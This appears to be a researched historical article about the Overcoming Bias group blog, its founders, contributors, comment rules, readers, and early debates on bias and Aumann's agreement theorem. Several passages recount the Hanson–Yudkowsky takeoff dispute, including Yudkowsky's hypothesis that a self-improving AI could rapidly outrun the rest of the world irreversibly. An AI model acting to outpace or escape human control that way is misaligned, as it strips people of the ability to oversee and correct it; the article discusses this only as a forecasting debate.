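# Overcoming Bias, 2006–2009: the blog where economists, Oxford philosophers and amateur futurists argued about AI

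## What was Overcoming Bias, and where did its founders come from?

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors in human reasoning and how to correct them. The economist Robin Hanson started it in November 2006. Its other main writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. The blog had support from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both academics and amateurs posted there, at first mostly about bias and disagreement and later also about the future of machine intelligence.

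The blog matters to the history of AI safety mainly because Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on it in late 2008. Both expected machines to match human ability some day, but they disagreed about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so fast that it outran the rest of the world. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and countries. Overcoming Bias stopped being a group blog in early 2009, when Yudkowsky moved to a new site, Less Wrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

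### The blog and its link to Oxford

Hanson published the first two posts on 20 November 2006, one of which explained how to join. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts up to 14 December, half of them by Hanson.

In his statement of purpose for Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people drift towards overconfidence and wishful thinking, and towards believing they have already noticed and corrected for these biases. He proposed spending slightly less effort on each particular question and slightly more on the general question of how to be less biased. This general question included common patterns of self-deception, statistical methods, aids to gathering data, and institutions that might discourage bias. Contributors could discuss other subjects if they illustrated a bias. The statement did not mention AI. Anyone could comment on most posts, but Hanson and his colleagues chose who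 could write them.

The same notice described the forum as "brought to you by" FHI, but stated that the views were those of individuals, that each author kept copyright, and that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed any of the content. On a later page, Overcoming Bias' *About*, Hanson and his co-writers added that none of the organisations they listed as supporters had ever paid them to blog. Would-be authors sent their essays to Hanson's address at George Mason University in Virginia, so Oxford does not seem to have handled the editing.

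Readers tied the blog to the institute more closely than the disclaimer did. Three days after the launch, a notice on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), announced the new site as part of the institute. A reader who wrote under the name nameandnature (2008) called it the institute's blog. FHI partly claimed the blog as its own work. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), lists the blog under outreach, apart from the academic research. Oxford probably gave Hanson a respectable name and a few writers, including Bostrom.

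### Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Hanson came to economics late. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, partly on AI, and then took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology. His best-known idea was the prediction market, in which people bet on questions such as whether an event will happen. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents is a collective estimate of about 30 per cent. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which moves the price and gives people a reason to reveal what they know.

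Hanson had worked on prediction markets since 1988, and helped design one for the US military's research agency between 2001 and 2003. The project ended in a press scandal. In *Robin Hanson*, a life story reposted by the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, he says the scandal helped him get tenure in 2005, because his colleagues liked seeing senators denounce him, and that tenure left him free to start blogging. He became a research associate of FHI at about the same time as the blog opened. He also says in the piece that he likes to argue by picking one claim and staying on it, instead of covering hundreds of issues. That preference matters for what happened on the mailing lists and later on the blog.

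Bostrom, a Swede, had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg and then physics and computational neuroscience. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence, that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The money for an institute came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that FHI received a small portion of this, enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, who later wrote FHI's final report.

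Much of the institute's early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that might improve memory. In 2007 it also held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for emulation the following year. Emulation became important to the takeoff dispute because it offers a way to build human-level machines without first understanding how intelligence works.

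Yudkowsky had no university post and had not taken the usual route to one. In 2006 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and since the 1990s he had been writing about how to design an AI. Hanson brought a theory of institutions and a habit of looking at long-run economic growth, and Bostrom brought academic standing and a concern with catastrophe. Yudkowsky contributed a very large amount of writing and an argument about the internal workings of minds.

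### The mailing lists

The three men had known one another's views for years before the blog began, through the Extropians list. This was an email discussion group for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits. Bostrom and Sandberg both joined it in the 1990s.

The best evidence is a debate Hanson organised in 1998 on the "singularity", which is what the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge called the upheaval he expected once greater-than-human minds existed. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject ranged so widely that nobody examined any one part of it closely. He invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians list in September. The invitees included Bostrom,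 Sandberg and Yudkowsky, as well as Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey, who both posted on Overcoming Bias in its first week.

The messages already contain much of the 2008 argument. On 11 September 1998 Hanson complained to the list that many people saw great and rapid change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Six days later he wrote to Yudkowsky, who seemed to him the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", by which Hanson meant a sudden and very rapid rise in world economic growth. He asked which earlier cases of growing intelligence Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and offered a list that included biological evolution, the world economy, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the record of AI research itself. If none of them counted, he wanted a concise statement of the theory and some account of what evidence could support it.

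Yudkowsky replied the same afternoon, "None, of course." He said he did not care about economic growth rates because the event would depend on concrete facts about minds and about technologies that can build things quickly. He hypothesized that an intelligence a few times greater than a human's would move very fast to nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and from there to billions of times human intelligence. For this to happen, human minds must be well short of the best possible, somebody must be able to match the brain's processing power and write an AI to use it, and an intelligence above a certain level must be able to improve itself or design a successor, with each gain helping to produce the next.

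As for evidence, Yudkowsky wrote that only people with technical knowledge could appreciate the valid reasons for thinking this the most likely outcome. That is a weak reply to Hanson, who had spent years programming AI, and Yudkowsky admitted in the same message that he was taking the engineer Eric Drexler's word on nanotechnology. But Hanson's request was also hard to meet, because if machines that redesign themselves really are a new kind of thing, we may learn little about them from the growth of cities, and somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough to use. The two men never settled this. Hanson had also asked about the growth of the economy, and Yudkowsky answered instead about the power of a mind.

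The next day Hanson asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review. But in December 1999, reading the newspapers' forecasts for the new millennium, he told the list that he must know half a dozen people who were better at forecasting than 99 per cent of the commentators in print (Hanson, 1999, *Futurism not so hard afterall?*). Many of that half-dozen had been on the list.

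Yudkowsky meanwhile started a list of his own, SL4 (short for "shock level 4"), for people who were ready to discuss the most startling future technologies. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by a participant who admits to a hazy memory of some of it, the main subject there was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The list faded after a couple of years, and conversation moved to a chat channel, which also faded. By that account, Overcoming Bias ended the lull that followed.

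### AI risk as a subject in 2006

Eight years after Hanson asked about published work, there was still little of it. In 2006 almost nobody at universities was working on the risks of advanced AI. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent. Ough writes that even the wider study of threats to humanity was not yet an established discipline. FHI took AI risk more seriously than most, but Sandberg writes that its members had discussed AI as an existential risk for years without making it a core part of their academic research. With three salaried researchers besides the director, and little unrestricted money, they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. This changed after 2009, when a chapter on AI outgrew the book on existential risk that Bostrom was writing. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

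The literature outside the universities was also thin. On 4 June 2006, in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent SL4, the Extropians and several other mailing lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky called the chapter on AI, still an unpublished draft, the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his term for AI whose goals are safe for humanity. He asked people to redirect their links to it from an older text, *Creating Friendly AI*.

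### What a blog could do that a list could not

On an email list, every member has the same standing and any thread can wander off topic. The blog was still a conversation among people who knew one another, but it was public, and a small group chose the authors and moderated the posts. Each post stayed at its own address with the comments underneath, where newcomers could find it. Hanson preferred to call this a "forum". In a remark that appears in Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, he explained that to him a forum meant authors mainly talking to one another, with outsiders welcome to listen or join in, whereas on a blog the authors shared the work of writing for an audience.

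Blogging appealed to Yudkowsky because it was faster than writing formal papers. In September 2007, after about a hundred posts, he explained in *Why I'm Blooking* that a paper took him four months of full-time work because he kept rewriting what he already had, while he could write most emails as fast as he could type. Blog posts fell somewhere in between. That August he had started writing one post a day as raw material for a book, trying to spend no more than an hour on each, or at most three. He kept this up until 2009. *Overcoming Bias* had a far larger audience than SL4, drawing about a quarter of a million page views a month in those years by Yudkowsky's account on his own site.

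### Why bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in thinking that skews many people's judgments in the same direction. The blog's writers began arguing over the definition within a week. Bostrom proposed defining bias as a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs in some domain one way. Hanson preferred to call it an error that people could avoid with little effort. Yudkowsky thought it better to start from the observed patterns of error than from any definition.

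Psychologists had been collecting those patterns since the 1970s. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky's other chapter for Bostrom's volume, surveys them, and the draft of 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006) gives a good idea of what the blog's writers had in mind. In one experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges wide enough that they were 98 per cent sure each held the true value. About 20 in 1,000 true values should then have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

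Another of the chapter's examples concerns forecasting directly. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension, and gave the higher figure. This cannot be right. For any two events A and B,

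P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. Detail makes a story easier to believe and less likely to be true. The effect builds up quickly: if a forecast needs seven independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the whole forecast has a chance of about 48 per cent.

This appealed to people who wrote about the far future, where a forecaster may wait decades to discover a mistake. In May 2006 Yudkowsky had posted a version of this section to SL4 and used it to criticise the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* he thought far too detailed to be true. "Someone will create AI" has to be at least as probable as "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the brain". He added that he had learned of this research only in 2003 and had then thrown out all his earlier futurism, including an estimate of a 90 per cent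 chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, which he calls "complete gibberish" in the chapter.

Hanson gave a more general reason in a 2007 comment on Econlib, an economics site. People could sensibly ignore their biases and get on with their causes if biases were usually small, but if biases in *choosing* causes are usually large, it is hard to justify giving them low priority. The argument depends on the errors being large and on people being able to learn to correct them, neither of which he showed there. The chapter has plenty of evidence that the errors are large, but its evidence on correcting them is less encouraging. Training in calibration cut one group's surprises from 34 per cent to 19 per cent, when the right figure was 2 per cent.

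Yudkowsky also thought the effort to overcome bias could go wrong, because people who learn about bias mostly use it against their opponents. His example in the chapter is about takeoff. The writer Joel Garreau had seemed to treat a slow rise in a mind's abilities as a more mature scenario than a very fast one. Yudkowsky answered that this was a technical question, and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve."

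Only the timing suggests that the chapter gave Hanson the idea for the blog. The last of these drafts came less than three months before the first post, and Bostrom, as editor, was also dealing with the subject that year. But Hanson does not mention the chapter in his account of how the blog began, and he had come to the theme separately. In 2005 he asked acquaintances to vote on his next project, and they chose a book about why people disagree and whether they do so honestly. Midas Oracle traced the blog back to that vote, half as a joke. FHI was also already interested in how to think well about very uncertain questions. The chapter does show that Yudkowsky arrived with much of his material prepared.

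## How did academics and outsiders come to argue on the same page?

Hanson had invited most of the first authors. In March 2007 he explained in *100,000 Visits* that having only a few contributors would have made the quality of posts easier to control, but that he and his colleagues had invited many people because they hoped for a conversation and a community. The invitations seem to have gone mainly to people he already knew from prediction markets, Oxford philosophy and the old mailing lists. Some of them had university jobs and others did not, but the blog's rules were much the same for both.

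### The first authors

The 48 posts that LessWrong Wiki lists for 20 November to 14 December 2006 came from nine people.

| Author | Posts | Occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hanson | 24 | Economist, George Mason University |
| Hal Finney | 9 | Software developer specialising in encryption |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 | Research fellow, Singularity Institute |
| Peter McCluskey | 3 | Programmer and private investor |
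| Nick Bostrom | 2 | Philosopher, director of FHI |
| Guy Kahane | 2 | Philosopher, Oxford |
| Paul Gowder | 1 | Lawyer, later a law professor |
| Nicholas Shackel | 1 | Philosopher |
| Adrian Tschoegl | 1 | Business-school academic |

Finney, Yudkowsky and McCluskey wrote 17 of the 24 posts that Hanson did not write. None of the three worked at a university, but Hanson already knew them, having invited them all to his singularity debate in 1998.

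Finney's standing came from email. When the blogger who wrote *Bias enumeration* recommended the new site in 2006, he was as excited to see Finney there as he was to see Hanson, and pointed readers to Finney's "thousands of excellent mailing list contributions". A long record of good messages seems to have given Finney some of the standing that academics get from publications. Readers could also miss the difference between academics and outsiders. The launch notice *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* introduced the contributors as a group of philosophers and named five of them, of whom only Bostrom was a professional philosopher.

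Volunteers built up the list gradually on a wiki and stopped at 14 December, so it covers less than four weeks, but for that period it appears complete or nearly so. The GreaterWrong archive of Yudkowsky's posts (2006) has the same five posts by him up to that date, and two more from later in the month. The posting rate is also consistent with Hanson's count. The list has 48 posts in 25 days, or 1.9 a day, and Hanson counted 229 in the first 116 days, or 2.0 a day. He had written 118 of those 229, so his share had hardly changed by March.

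Several people who had agreed to write were slow to start. Midas Oracle's launch report, *Overcoming Bias dot com*, announced 14 authors, "academic or not", five of them from the field of prediction markets. At least five of the 14, including the owner of Midas Oracle, had posted nothing by 14 December.

A year later, in December 2007, eight people had made ten or more posts: Stuart Armstrong, David Balan, Bostrom, Finney, Andrew Gelman, Hanson, James Miller and Yudkowsky. Balan was an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, Miller an economist at Smith College, and Gelman a statistician at Columbia University. Armstrong was a mathematician who later joined FHI. Finney and Yudkowsky were still regulars, but McCluskey no longer was, and professional economists had become more prominent.

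Other people wrote less often. The economist Justin Wolfers wrote four posts in 2007, by Midas Oracle's count, and later moved to the much larger blog Freakonomics. A reader's selection called *Great rationality posts in the OB archives*, which runs to June 2007, includes pieces by Sandberg and Carl Shulman. Shulman came back in 2012 as one of Hanson's co-bloggers. In all, the blog had "a few dozen authors", according to its About page.

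### How an outsider could get in

People Hanson had not invited could apply to contribute to Overcoming Bias. Under the blog's founding notice, from November 2006, they sent him a link to a thoughtful essay about bias, which could already have appeared elsewhere. Hanson did not ask for a degree, a job title or a reference. This gave an opening to self-taught writers, who would have struggled to get the same essay into a journal, but it depended on Hanson's judgement and favoured people who already wrote essays. One reader asked in the comments whether three brief sample posts would do instead, since most of what appeared on the blog was short.

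Hanson then asked each author to make half of their posts accessible to a wide audience. In *Contributors: Be Half Accessible*, he described the site as a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts, and asked for as many posts about news, events and readable papers as about theory. He argued that most readers would leave if they mainly saw formal discussion of epistemology or of Bayesian theory, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence. He also thought that a group which only talked in generalities, and rarely tackled specific biases and hard cases, could not be very committed to overcoming bias. The post has no date, but it is missing from the list that ends on 14 December 2006, so he probably wrote it after that.

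This helped writers without academic training, because they could do at least half of what Hanson wanted as well as a professor could. It was probably harder on the professional philosophers. When two readers asked for more philosophy, one of the hosts replied that Overcoming Bias had at least four professional philosophers among its contributors, but that epistemology was not the main focus.

Hanson also asked for short posts, ideally "a screenful of text or less". When readers objected that some ideas need more room, a contributor, apparently Hanson, answered that even the most technical papers have abstracts of about a hundred words. The contributor advised putting an idea that needed a whole paper into a paper, with a summary on the blog, and said most other ideas could be split across several posts. Short posts are quick to write, which suited people with other jobs. But people who already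 wrote papers could more easily follow the advice to put the full argument in one.

Yudkowsky split his ideas into parts, but the parts were not short. GreaterWrong lists *The Modesty Argument*, his post of 10 December 2006, as a ten-minute read. In November 2007 he wrote 40,965 words of posts, or nearly 1,400 a day. Hanson evidently treated the length limit as advice. This mattered a great deal to Yudkowsky, because he could set out a long chain of reasoning in public, one instalment a day, without needing an academic referee to approve any of it.

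### The rules for comments

The founding notice asked only that comments be polite, on topic and not very long. The editors' best-known rule came later and set numbers for the sidebar, which showed the ten most recent comments from the whole site. Usually no more than two of the ten should be by the same person, rarely three, and never four. The editors explained this in *2 of 10 not 3 total*, a notice probably from 2008, because some readers mistakenly believed that they could comment only three times in any one discussion. Someone who wanted to answer four critics could answer two of them and then wait for other people to write something. The editors wanted to stop one person from dominating a thread and to let others reply to one another.

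Readers pointed out that the rule did not fit this aim very well. A person could break it with three comments in three different discussions, without dominating any of them. It was also harder on people in distant time zones, who might be writing when nobody else was. Several readers blamed the software, which showed comments in one flat sequence and split long discussions over multiple pages, so it was often hard to tell who was answering whom.

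The current About page of Overcoming Bias has the same rule about the sidebar, along with a 500-word limit on comments and a request to use only one name. Hanson last revised that page in or after 2013, so the 500-word limit may not date from the group blog. The page also exempts a post's author from the limit on how often people may comment, so an author could answer every critic immediately.

Even so, commenters had some influence. In October 2008 nameandnature, a reader who liked Yudkowsky's writing, said that because Yudkowsky was self-taught, he needed his "likewise very clever" commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground, had missed the standard arguments against his position, or was using a term in a non-standard way. One example was Yudkowsky's claim that his moral views were not a form of moral relativism. Referees do roughly the same for academic papers, but the commenters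 did it after publication and Yudkowsky was free to ignore them.

### Whom Hanson called an amateur

On 7 December 2006, in *Alas Amateur Futurism*, Hanson complained about the people whom the press asked about the future. *New Scientist* had just printed predictions by leading scientists, Bostrom among them, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had been in the news with his views on humanity's future in space. Hanson sorted the usual voices into four groups: famous scientists who felt qualified to talk about everything, public intellectuals who used possible futures to illustrate ideas they were already promoting, gadget salesmen, and advocates for a cause. He thought the press overlooked analysts who spend much of their time working out what the future will or could be like.

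By this definition, a Nobel laureate could be an amateur and someone without a degree could be a specialist, depending on how they spent their working hours. The standard was convenient for Hanson's own circle, many of whom had discussed the future unpaid for a decade or more. It is harder to apply to Yudkowsky, who spent his time on the future of AI but also fits Hanson's description of an advocate, someone with a cause who thinks that the stakes "could not be higher". Hanson did not say how to treat a specialist who is also an advocate.

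The comments under this post show how the blog mixed academics and outsiders. A commenter whom Hanson called Nick, probably Bostrom, had looked at a few of the *New Scientist* entries and found scientists making predictions mainly about their own fields, which seemed reasonable to him. He added professional futurists as a fifth group and said he thought their real job was often to entertain companies and get staff used to a direction the managers had already chosen. He suggested listening to venture capitalists who invest their own money, at least about near-term products, because they have a reason to be right. Yudkowsky wrote that futurism was a branch of the entertainment industry and told everyone to "deal with it".

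Finney then suggested that predicting the future might be essentially impossible, because accurate predictions are very rare even though anyone who could make them would earn great rewards. Hanson replied that he had belonged to a group that foresaw the World Wide Web well before the public did, and that its members were probably worse off for it on average. If good forecasts are not rewarded, their rarity is weaker evidence that nobody can make them.

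A reader called Chris A, who had to plan for risks on his own projects, pressed the point further. He wrote that oil companies can forecast how long a platform will take to build because they have built many and have good models. Nobody has such a model for the future in general, so he asked how anyone could tell a good forecast from a lucky guess. Hanson answered that one can check calibration by seeing whether about 90 per cent of the forecasts made with 90 per cent confidence came true. A forecaster who passes has useful information even without a scientifically valid model. This answer works well for someone who makes many forecasts that come due quickly, but it helps much less with a single event decades away, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

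### The readers

Many of the early readers came from economics blogs. Hanson's colleagues at George Mason wrote some of the most popular ones, and in August 2007 an Econlib writer could assume that readers had already heard of him from three different bloggers (Econlib, 2007). The next month a commenter at Econlib listed the five blogs he followed, and Overcoming Bias was the only one not mainly about economics or politics. Even Yudkowsky calls it an "econblog" on his site.

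The blog also got some attention in the wider press. Tyler Cowen, another of Hanson's colleagues, recommended it to readers of the magazine *Foreign Policy* in *Expert Sitings* (Cowen, 2007), along with an economics podcast and a political scientist's blog on trade. He described a site with daily tips for beating biases such as groupthink and underestimating how long a project will take. He did not mention AI.

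Traffic grew quickly. In its first 116 days the blog had 100,019 visits, 221,616 page views and 3,189 comments, or about 57,000 page views a month and 14 comments a post. Yudkowsky put the figure for August 2007 to May 2009 at a quarter of a million page views a month, more than four times as high. His daily posts began at the start of that period and probably account for some of the growth, though their effect can't be separated from that of Hanson's posts.

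Some of the new readers came through Reddit, a site where users vote links up or down. In December 2007 Yudkowsky's post "When None Dare Urge Restraint", about the American reaction to the 11 September attacks, reached first place there under a headline a reader had written. Yudkowsky was pleased but uneasy, because he thought political posts attracted worse discussion and people should first practise clear thinking on subjects that do not make them angry. Still, he saw some value in being "a little relevant every now and then".

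Outsiders also criticised Overcoming Bias early on. In March 2007 the blog POSIWID recommended it but noted that its contributors tended to discuss the causes of bias more than the remedies, and other people's biases more than their own.

The first meetup in the San Francisco Bay Area was on 21 February 2008, at a Sichuan restaurant in Millbrae. In *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae Thu Feb 21 7pm* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that 15 people would definitely come, 27 might, and Hanson would be there. A student away at college wrote that he was jealous, and the economist Barkley Rosser joked with Yudkowsky about Cowen's restaurant guide. The previous summer, Rosser had written on Econlib that Yudkowsky could be "especially arrogant and biased", but was also provocative and clearly very smart. By November 2008 a reader was planning regular meetings, according to *Bay Area Meetup 11/17 8PM Menlo Park*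 (2008).

### Should rationalists meet at all?

That same month Hanson published a post that seemed to count against such meetings. *The Evil Pleasure* quoted an article in *Nature* by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who argued that people who profess a faith accept claims that have no evidence behind them and that other groups find ridiculous. This shows that they will follow their own group's norms simply because they are the group's norms. Hanson thought this went well beyond religion. He wrote that people enjoy believing something that their friends believe and most others do not, and enjoy even more letting everyone know it. He called this feeling "EVIL" and told readers to learn to be horrified by it. He accepted that evidence may sometimes force them to disagree with the majority, but said they should take no pleasure in it.

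Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, replied on Econlib (2008) that by that reasoning Hanson should stop holding meetups, since the people who came surely enjoyed their shared quest and looked down on outsiders. Caplan did not want the meetups to stop, and argued that social pressure can work against bias as well as for it. The George Mason economists had lunch together under a rule of "bet or change your mind", and anyone who would do neither lost status, so they all thought more carefully. Caplan had watched the Ayn Rand Institute drive out the philosopher David Kelley in 1989, so he knew that clubs devoted to reason could go wrong, but he did not think this was a reason to have none.

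Hanson had not said that people should stay at home. Some of Caplan's readers thought Hanson meant that you may enjoy your friends' company but should not enjoy being right when others are wrong. This reading fits a clarification Hanson added on 6 November, which said that the feeling is mainly about agreeing with an in-group against an out-group. Other readers defended the pleasure itself. One argued that it would merely lead people to look for subjects on which the public is mistaken, and that there are plenty of those. Another thought that shared beliefs help people trust one another, and that this is sometimes worth losing a little objectivity.

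Caplan's example is strong for questions that a bet can settle, but weaker for the questions Hanson and Yudkowsky were about to argue over. Two people who disagree about what AI will do in thirty years can bet on it, but the group may have to wait thirty years to find out which of them should have changed his mind.

### Who was missing

None of the nine early authors, and none of the eight most frequent contributors of December 2007, was a working researcher in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Gelman, a statistician, was perhaps the closest. Hanson had left AI research in about 1993, and Yudkowsky worked outside the university and company laboratories where most of the research took place. Hanson had complained in December 2006 that journalists left out the people who study the future for a living, and his blog's discussions of AI had a similar gap.

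It is harder to tell who wrote the comments. The people who commented on the founding notice and *Alas Amateur Futurism* included the project planner Chris A and someone who had written a book about the brain, and none of them mentioned doing research in machine learning. But these are a few dozen comments out of many thousands, and most commenters gave only a first name or a nickname. Some AI researchers may well have read the blog and commented.

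Machine-learning researchers were absent from the blog's authors because Hanson recruited people he knew to write about bias. Going by titles and summaries, none of the first 48 posts was about AI, so a machine-learning researcher had no particular reason to apply in 2006. By the time the subject changed to AI, the group of regular writers was already in place.

This affected the kind of evidence people used when AI came up. In the comments under the Econlib post of August 2007, a reader called Matthew C said he had given up on Overcoming Bias because it had become an echo chamber. He finally quit over a comment there that treated Yudkowsky as the leader of a project that might irreversibly determine the whole future. A reader called Cynic replied that people should expect the project to fail, given the history of AI and the small share of the world's computer experts who worked with Yudkowsky,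 but that a self-improving AI would still be irreversible if anyone built one. Cynic's reasoning was sensible, but it rested on AI's general track record. A researcher could have added what the methods of the time could do and where they were stuck.

Both groups of authors also lacked women and psychologists, although the blog drew constantly on psychologists' experiments. The readers seem to have been nearly all male too, if the early users of Less Wrong are any guide. Of the 166 people who answered the questionnaire reported in *Survey Results*, 160 were men. The two audiences overlapped, since 302 people in the *2011 Survey Results*, or 27.7 per cent, said they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. But surveys of Less Wrong users leave out the Overcoming Bias readers who never moved to the new site.

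## What did they argue about before they turned to AI?

In the blog's first weeks, its writers were most divided over disagreement itself. Hanson believed that two honest people who know each other's opinions on a question of fact should rarely keep disagreeing. Finney agreed with him, but two of the professional philosophers did not. Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics behind Hanson's view but not the advice that seemed to follow from it.

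### Aumann's theorem

The mathematics comes from Robert Aumann, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. His 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree* proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge between them.

A *prior* is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The people in Aumann's theorem are Bayesians, so they use the rules of probability to get from prior to posterior. If they share a prior, they would believe the same things given the same information. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Two people who watch something happen, and see each other watching, have common knowledge of it.

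Suppose an urn holds either two-thirds red balls or two-thirds white balls, with equal odds. One person draws a ball in private, sees that it is red and puts it back. For this person,

P(mostly red | red ball) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

A second person does the same, draws white, and gets 1/3. They then tell each other their probabilities and nothing else. Each knows that the other drew one ball, so 2/3 must mean red and 1/3 white. Drawing one ball of each colour is equally likely from either urn (2/3 × 1/3 in both cases), so both people change their probability to 1/2.

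Two people can also agree on a number higher or lower than either of their starting estimates. If both had drawn red, each would have started at 2/3 and moved to 4/5 after hearing the other's estimate.

Aumann gives a similar example with a coin of unknown bias and then makes it harder. Each person tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets three tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other has made, so neither can work out what the other saw. They have to keep revising their probabilities and announcing the new ones until, by Aumann's result, the two are equal.

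The proof is short. Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person knows only which cell contains the true state. If the two people's probabilities for an event, q1 and q2, are common knowledge, then some set of states S contains the true state and consists entirely of cells in which the first person's probability is q1. The probability of the event given S is therefore also q1. S also consists entirely of cells in which the second person's probability is q2, so the probability given S is q2. Because the two people share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given S, so q1 = q2. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it trivial once the framework was in place.

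The two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event is "a or d". The first person can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the second only whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. If the true state is a, the first person's probability for the event is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They still disagree because the second person cannot rule out c, and in c the first person would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

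Aumann saw that people who respect each other often disagree, which could count as evidence against shared priors. He thought it was inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of the systematic errors that Tversky and Kahneman had described two years earlier. So the theorem was connected to bias from the start.

### Hanson and Cowen on honesty

Nobody meets Aumann's conditions exactly, so the theorem seemed to have little to do with ordinary arguments. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) reviewed later work by economists who had relaxed most of the conditions. In their example, John and Mary glimpse a car speeding away after a noise in the street. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John is honest and would think as she does given the same information, she can learn something about what he saw from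 his opinion. She has no reason to prefer her own glimpse just because it was hers. If her eyesight is better, they should both give her opinion more weight and still end up agreeing.

If John and Mary each think there is only a small chance that they misunderstood each other, the gap between their opinions must still be small. They can even have many biases, provided that some part of each mind corrects for them, as a sensible chief executive might correct the reports of foolish staff. Agreement need not take impossibly long either. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson showed that two Bayesians can get within ε of each other, except with probability δ, by exchanging a number of bits that grows roughly as 1/(δε²). If δ and ε are both 10 per cent, this is about a thousand bits.

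The theory also predicts that in such a conversation, after Mary gives her estimate, she should not be able to guess whether John's next one will be higher or lower than hers. If she could, she should already have adjusted her estimate in that direction. Real people can usually guess easily. If John first says that the car is six years old and Mary says three, his next figure will probably be more than three.

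Economists cannot relax the condition that people share a prior. Two people with different priors can disagree forever, and theorists do not agree about which differences in priors are rational. Cowen and Hanson therefore asked the easier question of whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others. They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise this sort of vanity in a boss or a rival, but much everyday disagreement seems to depend on each side assuming, without much evidence, that it reasons better than the other. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreement dishonest, although they think those who disagree this way are mostly deceiving themselves rather than lying.

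They also tried to estimate how many people are "meta-rational", by which they mean honest truth-seekers who understand the theory and do not favour themselves. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with others chosen at random, the expected number of pairs who find each other and stop disagreeing is

f²CN/2.

If there are two million academics, each has a thousand conversations, and one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, there should be ten pairs of meta-rational academics who have talked to each other. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from cases that looked more like a cult or a fan club, and concluded that hardly anyone has good reason to think they are meta-rational.

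Cowen and Hanson admit that the calculation depends on meta-rational people being able to recognise one another. I think the inference of hypocrisy is a weaker step, and readers could easily miss it. Someone who calls a boss vain usually means that the boss lacks evidence for a high self-opinion, and she may sincerely believe that evidence supports her own. She could be wrong about this without being a hypocrite.

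Amateurs had a part in this work well before the blog existed. Cowen and Hanson thank Finney, Yudkowsky, McCluskey and Bostrom for comments, alongside the Nobel-winning economist James Buchanan. In 2001 Finney had told the Extropians list that two Bayesians must surely approach a compromise step by step. Someone, apparently Hanson, answered that no formal model of the process worked like that. In the meantime Finney had read one of the technical papers and given up his intuition. In March 2005 he was making Hanson's case to others on the list. He asked Russell Wallace, who disagreed with one of Yudkowsky's estimates, whether he would have reached the same estimate after living through Yudkowsky's experiences. Wallace said no, because beliefs also depend on genes and general experience, an answer that amounts to rejecting the shared prior.

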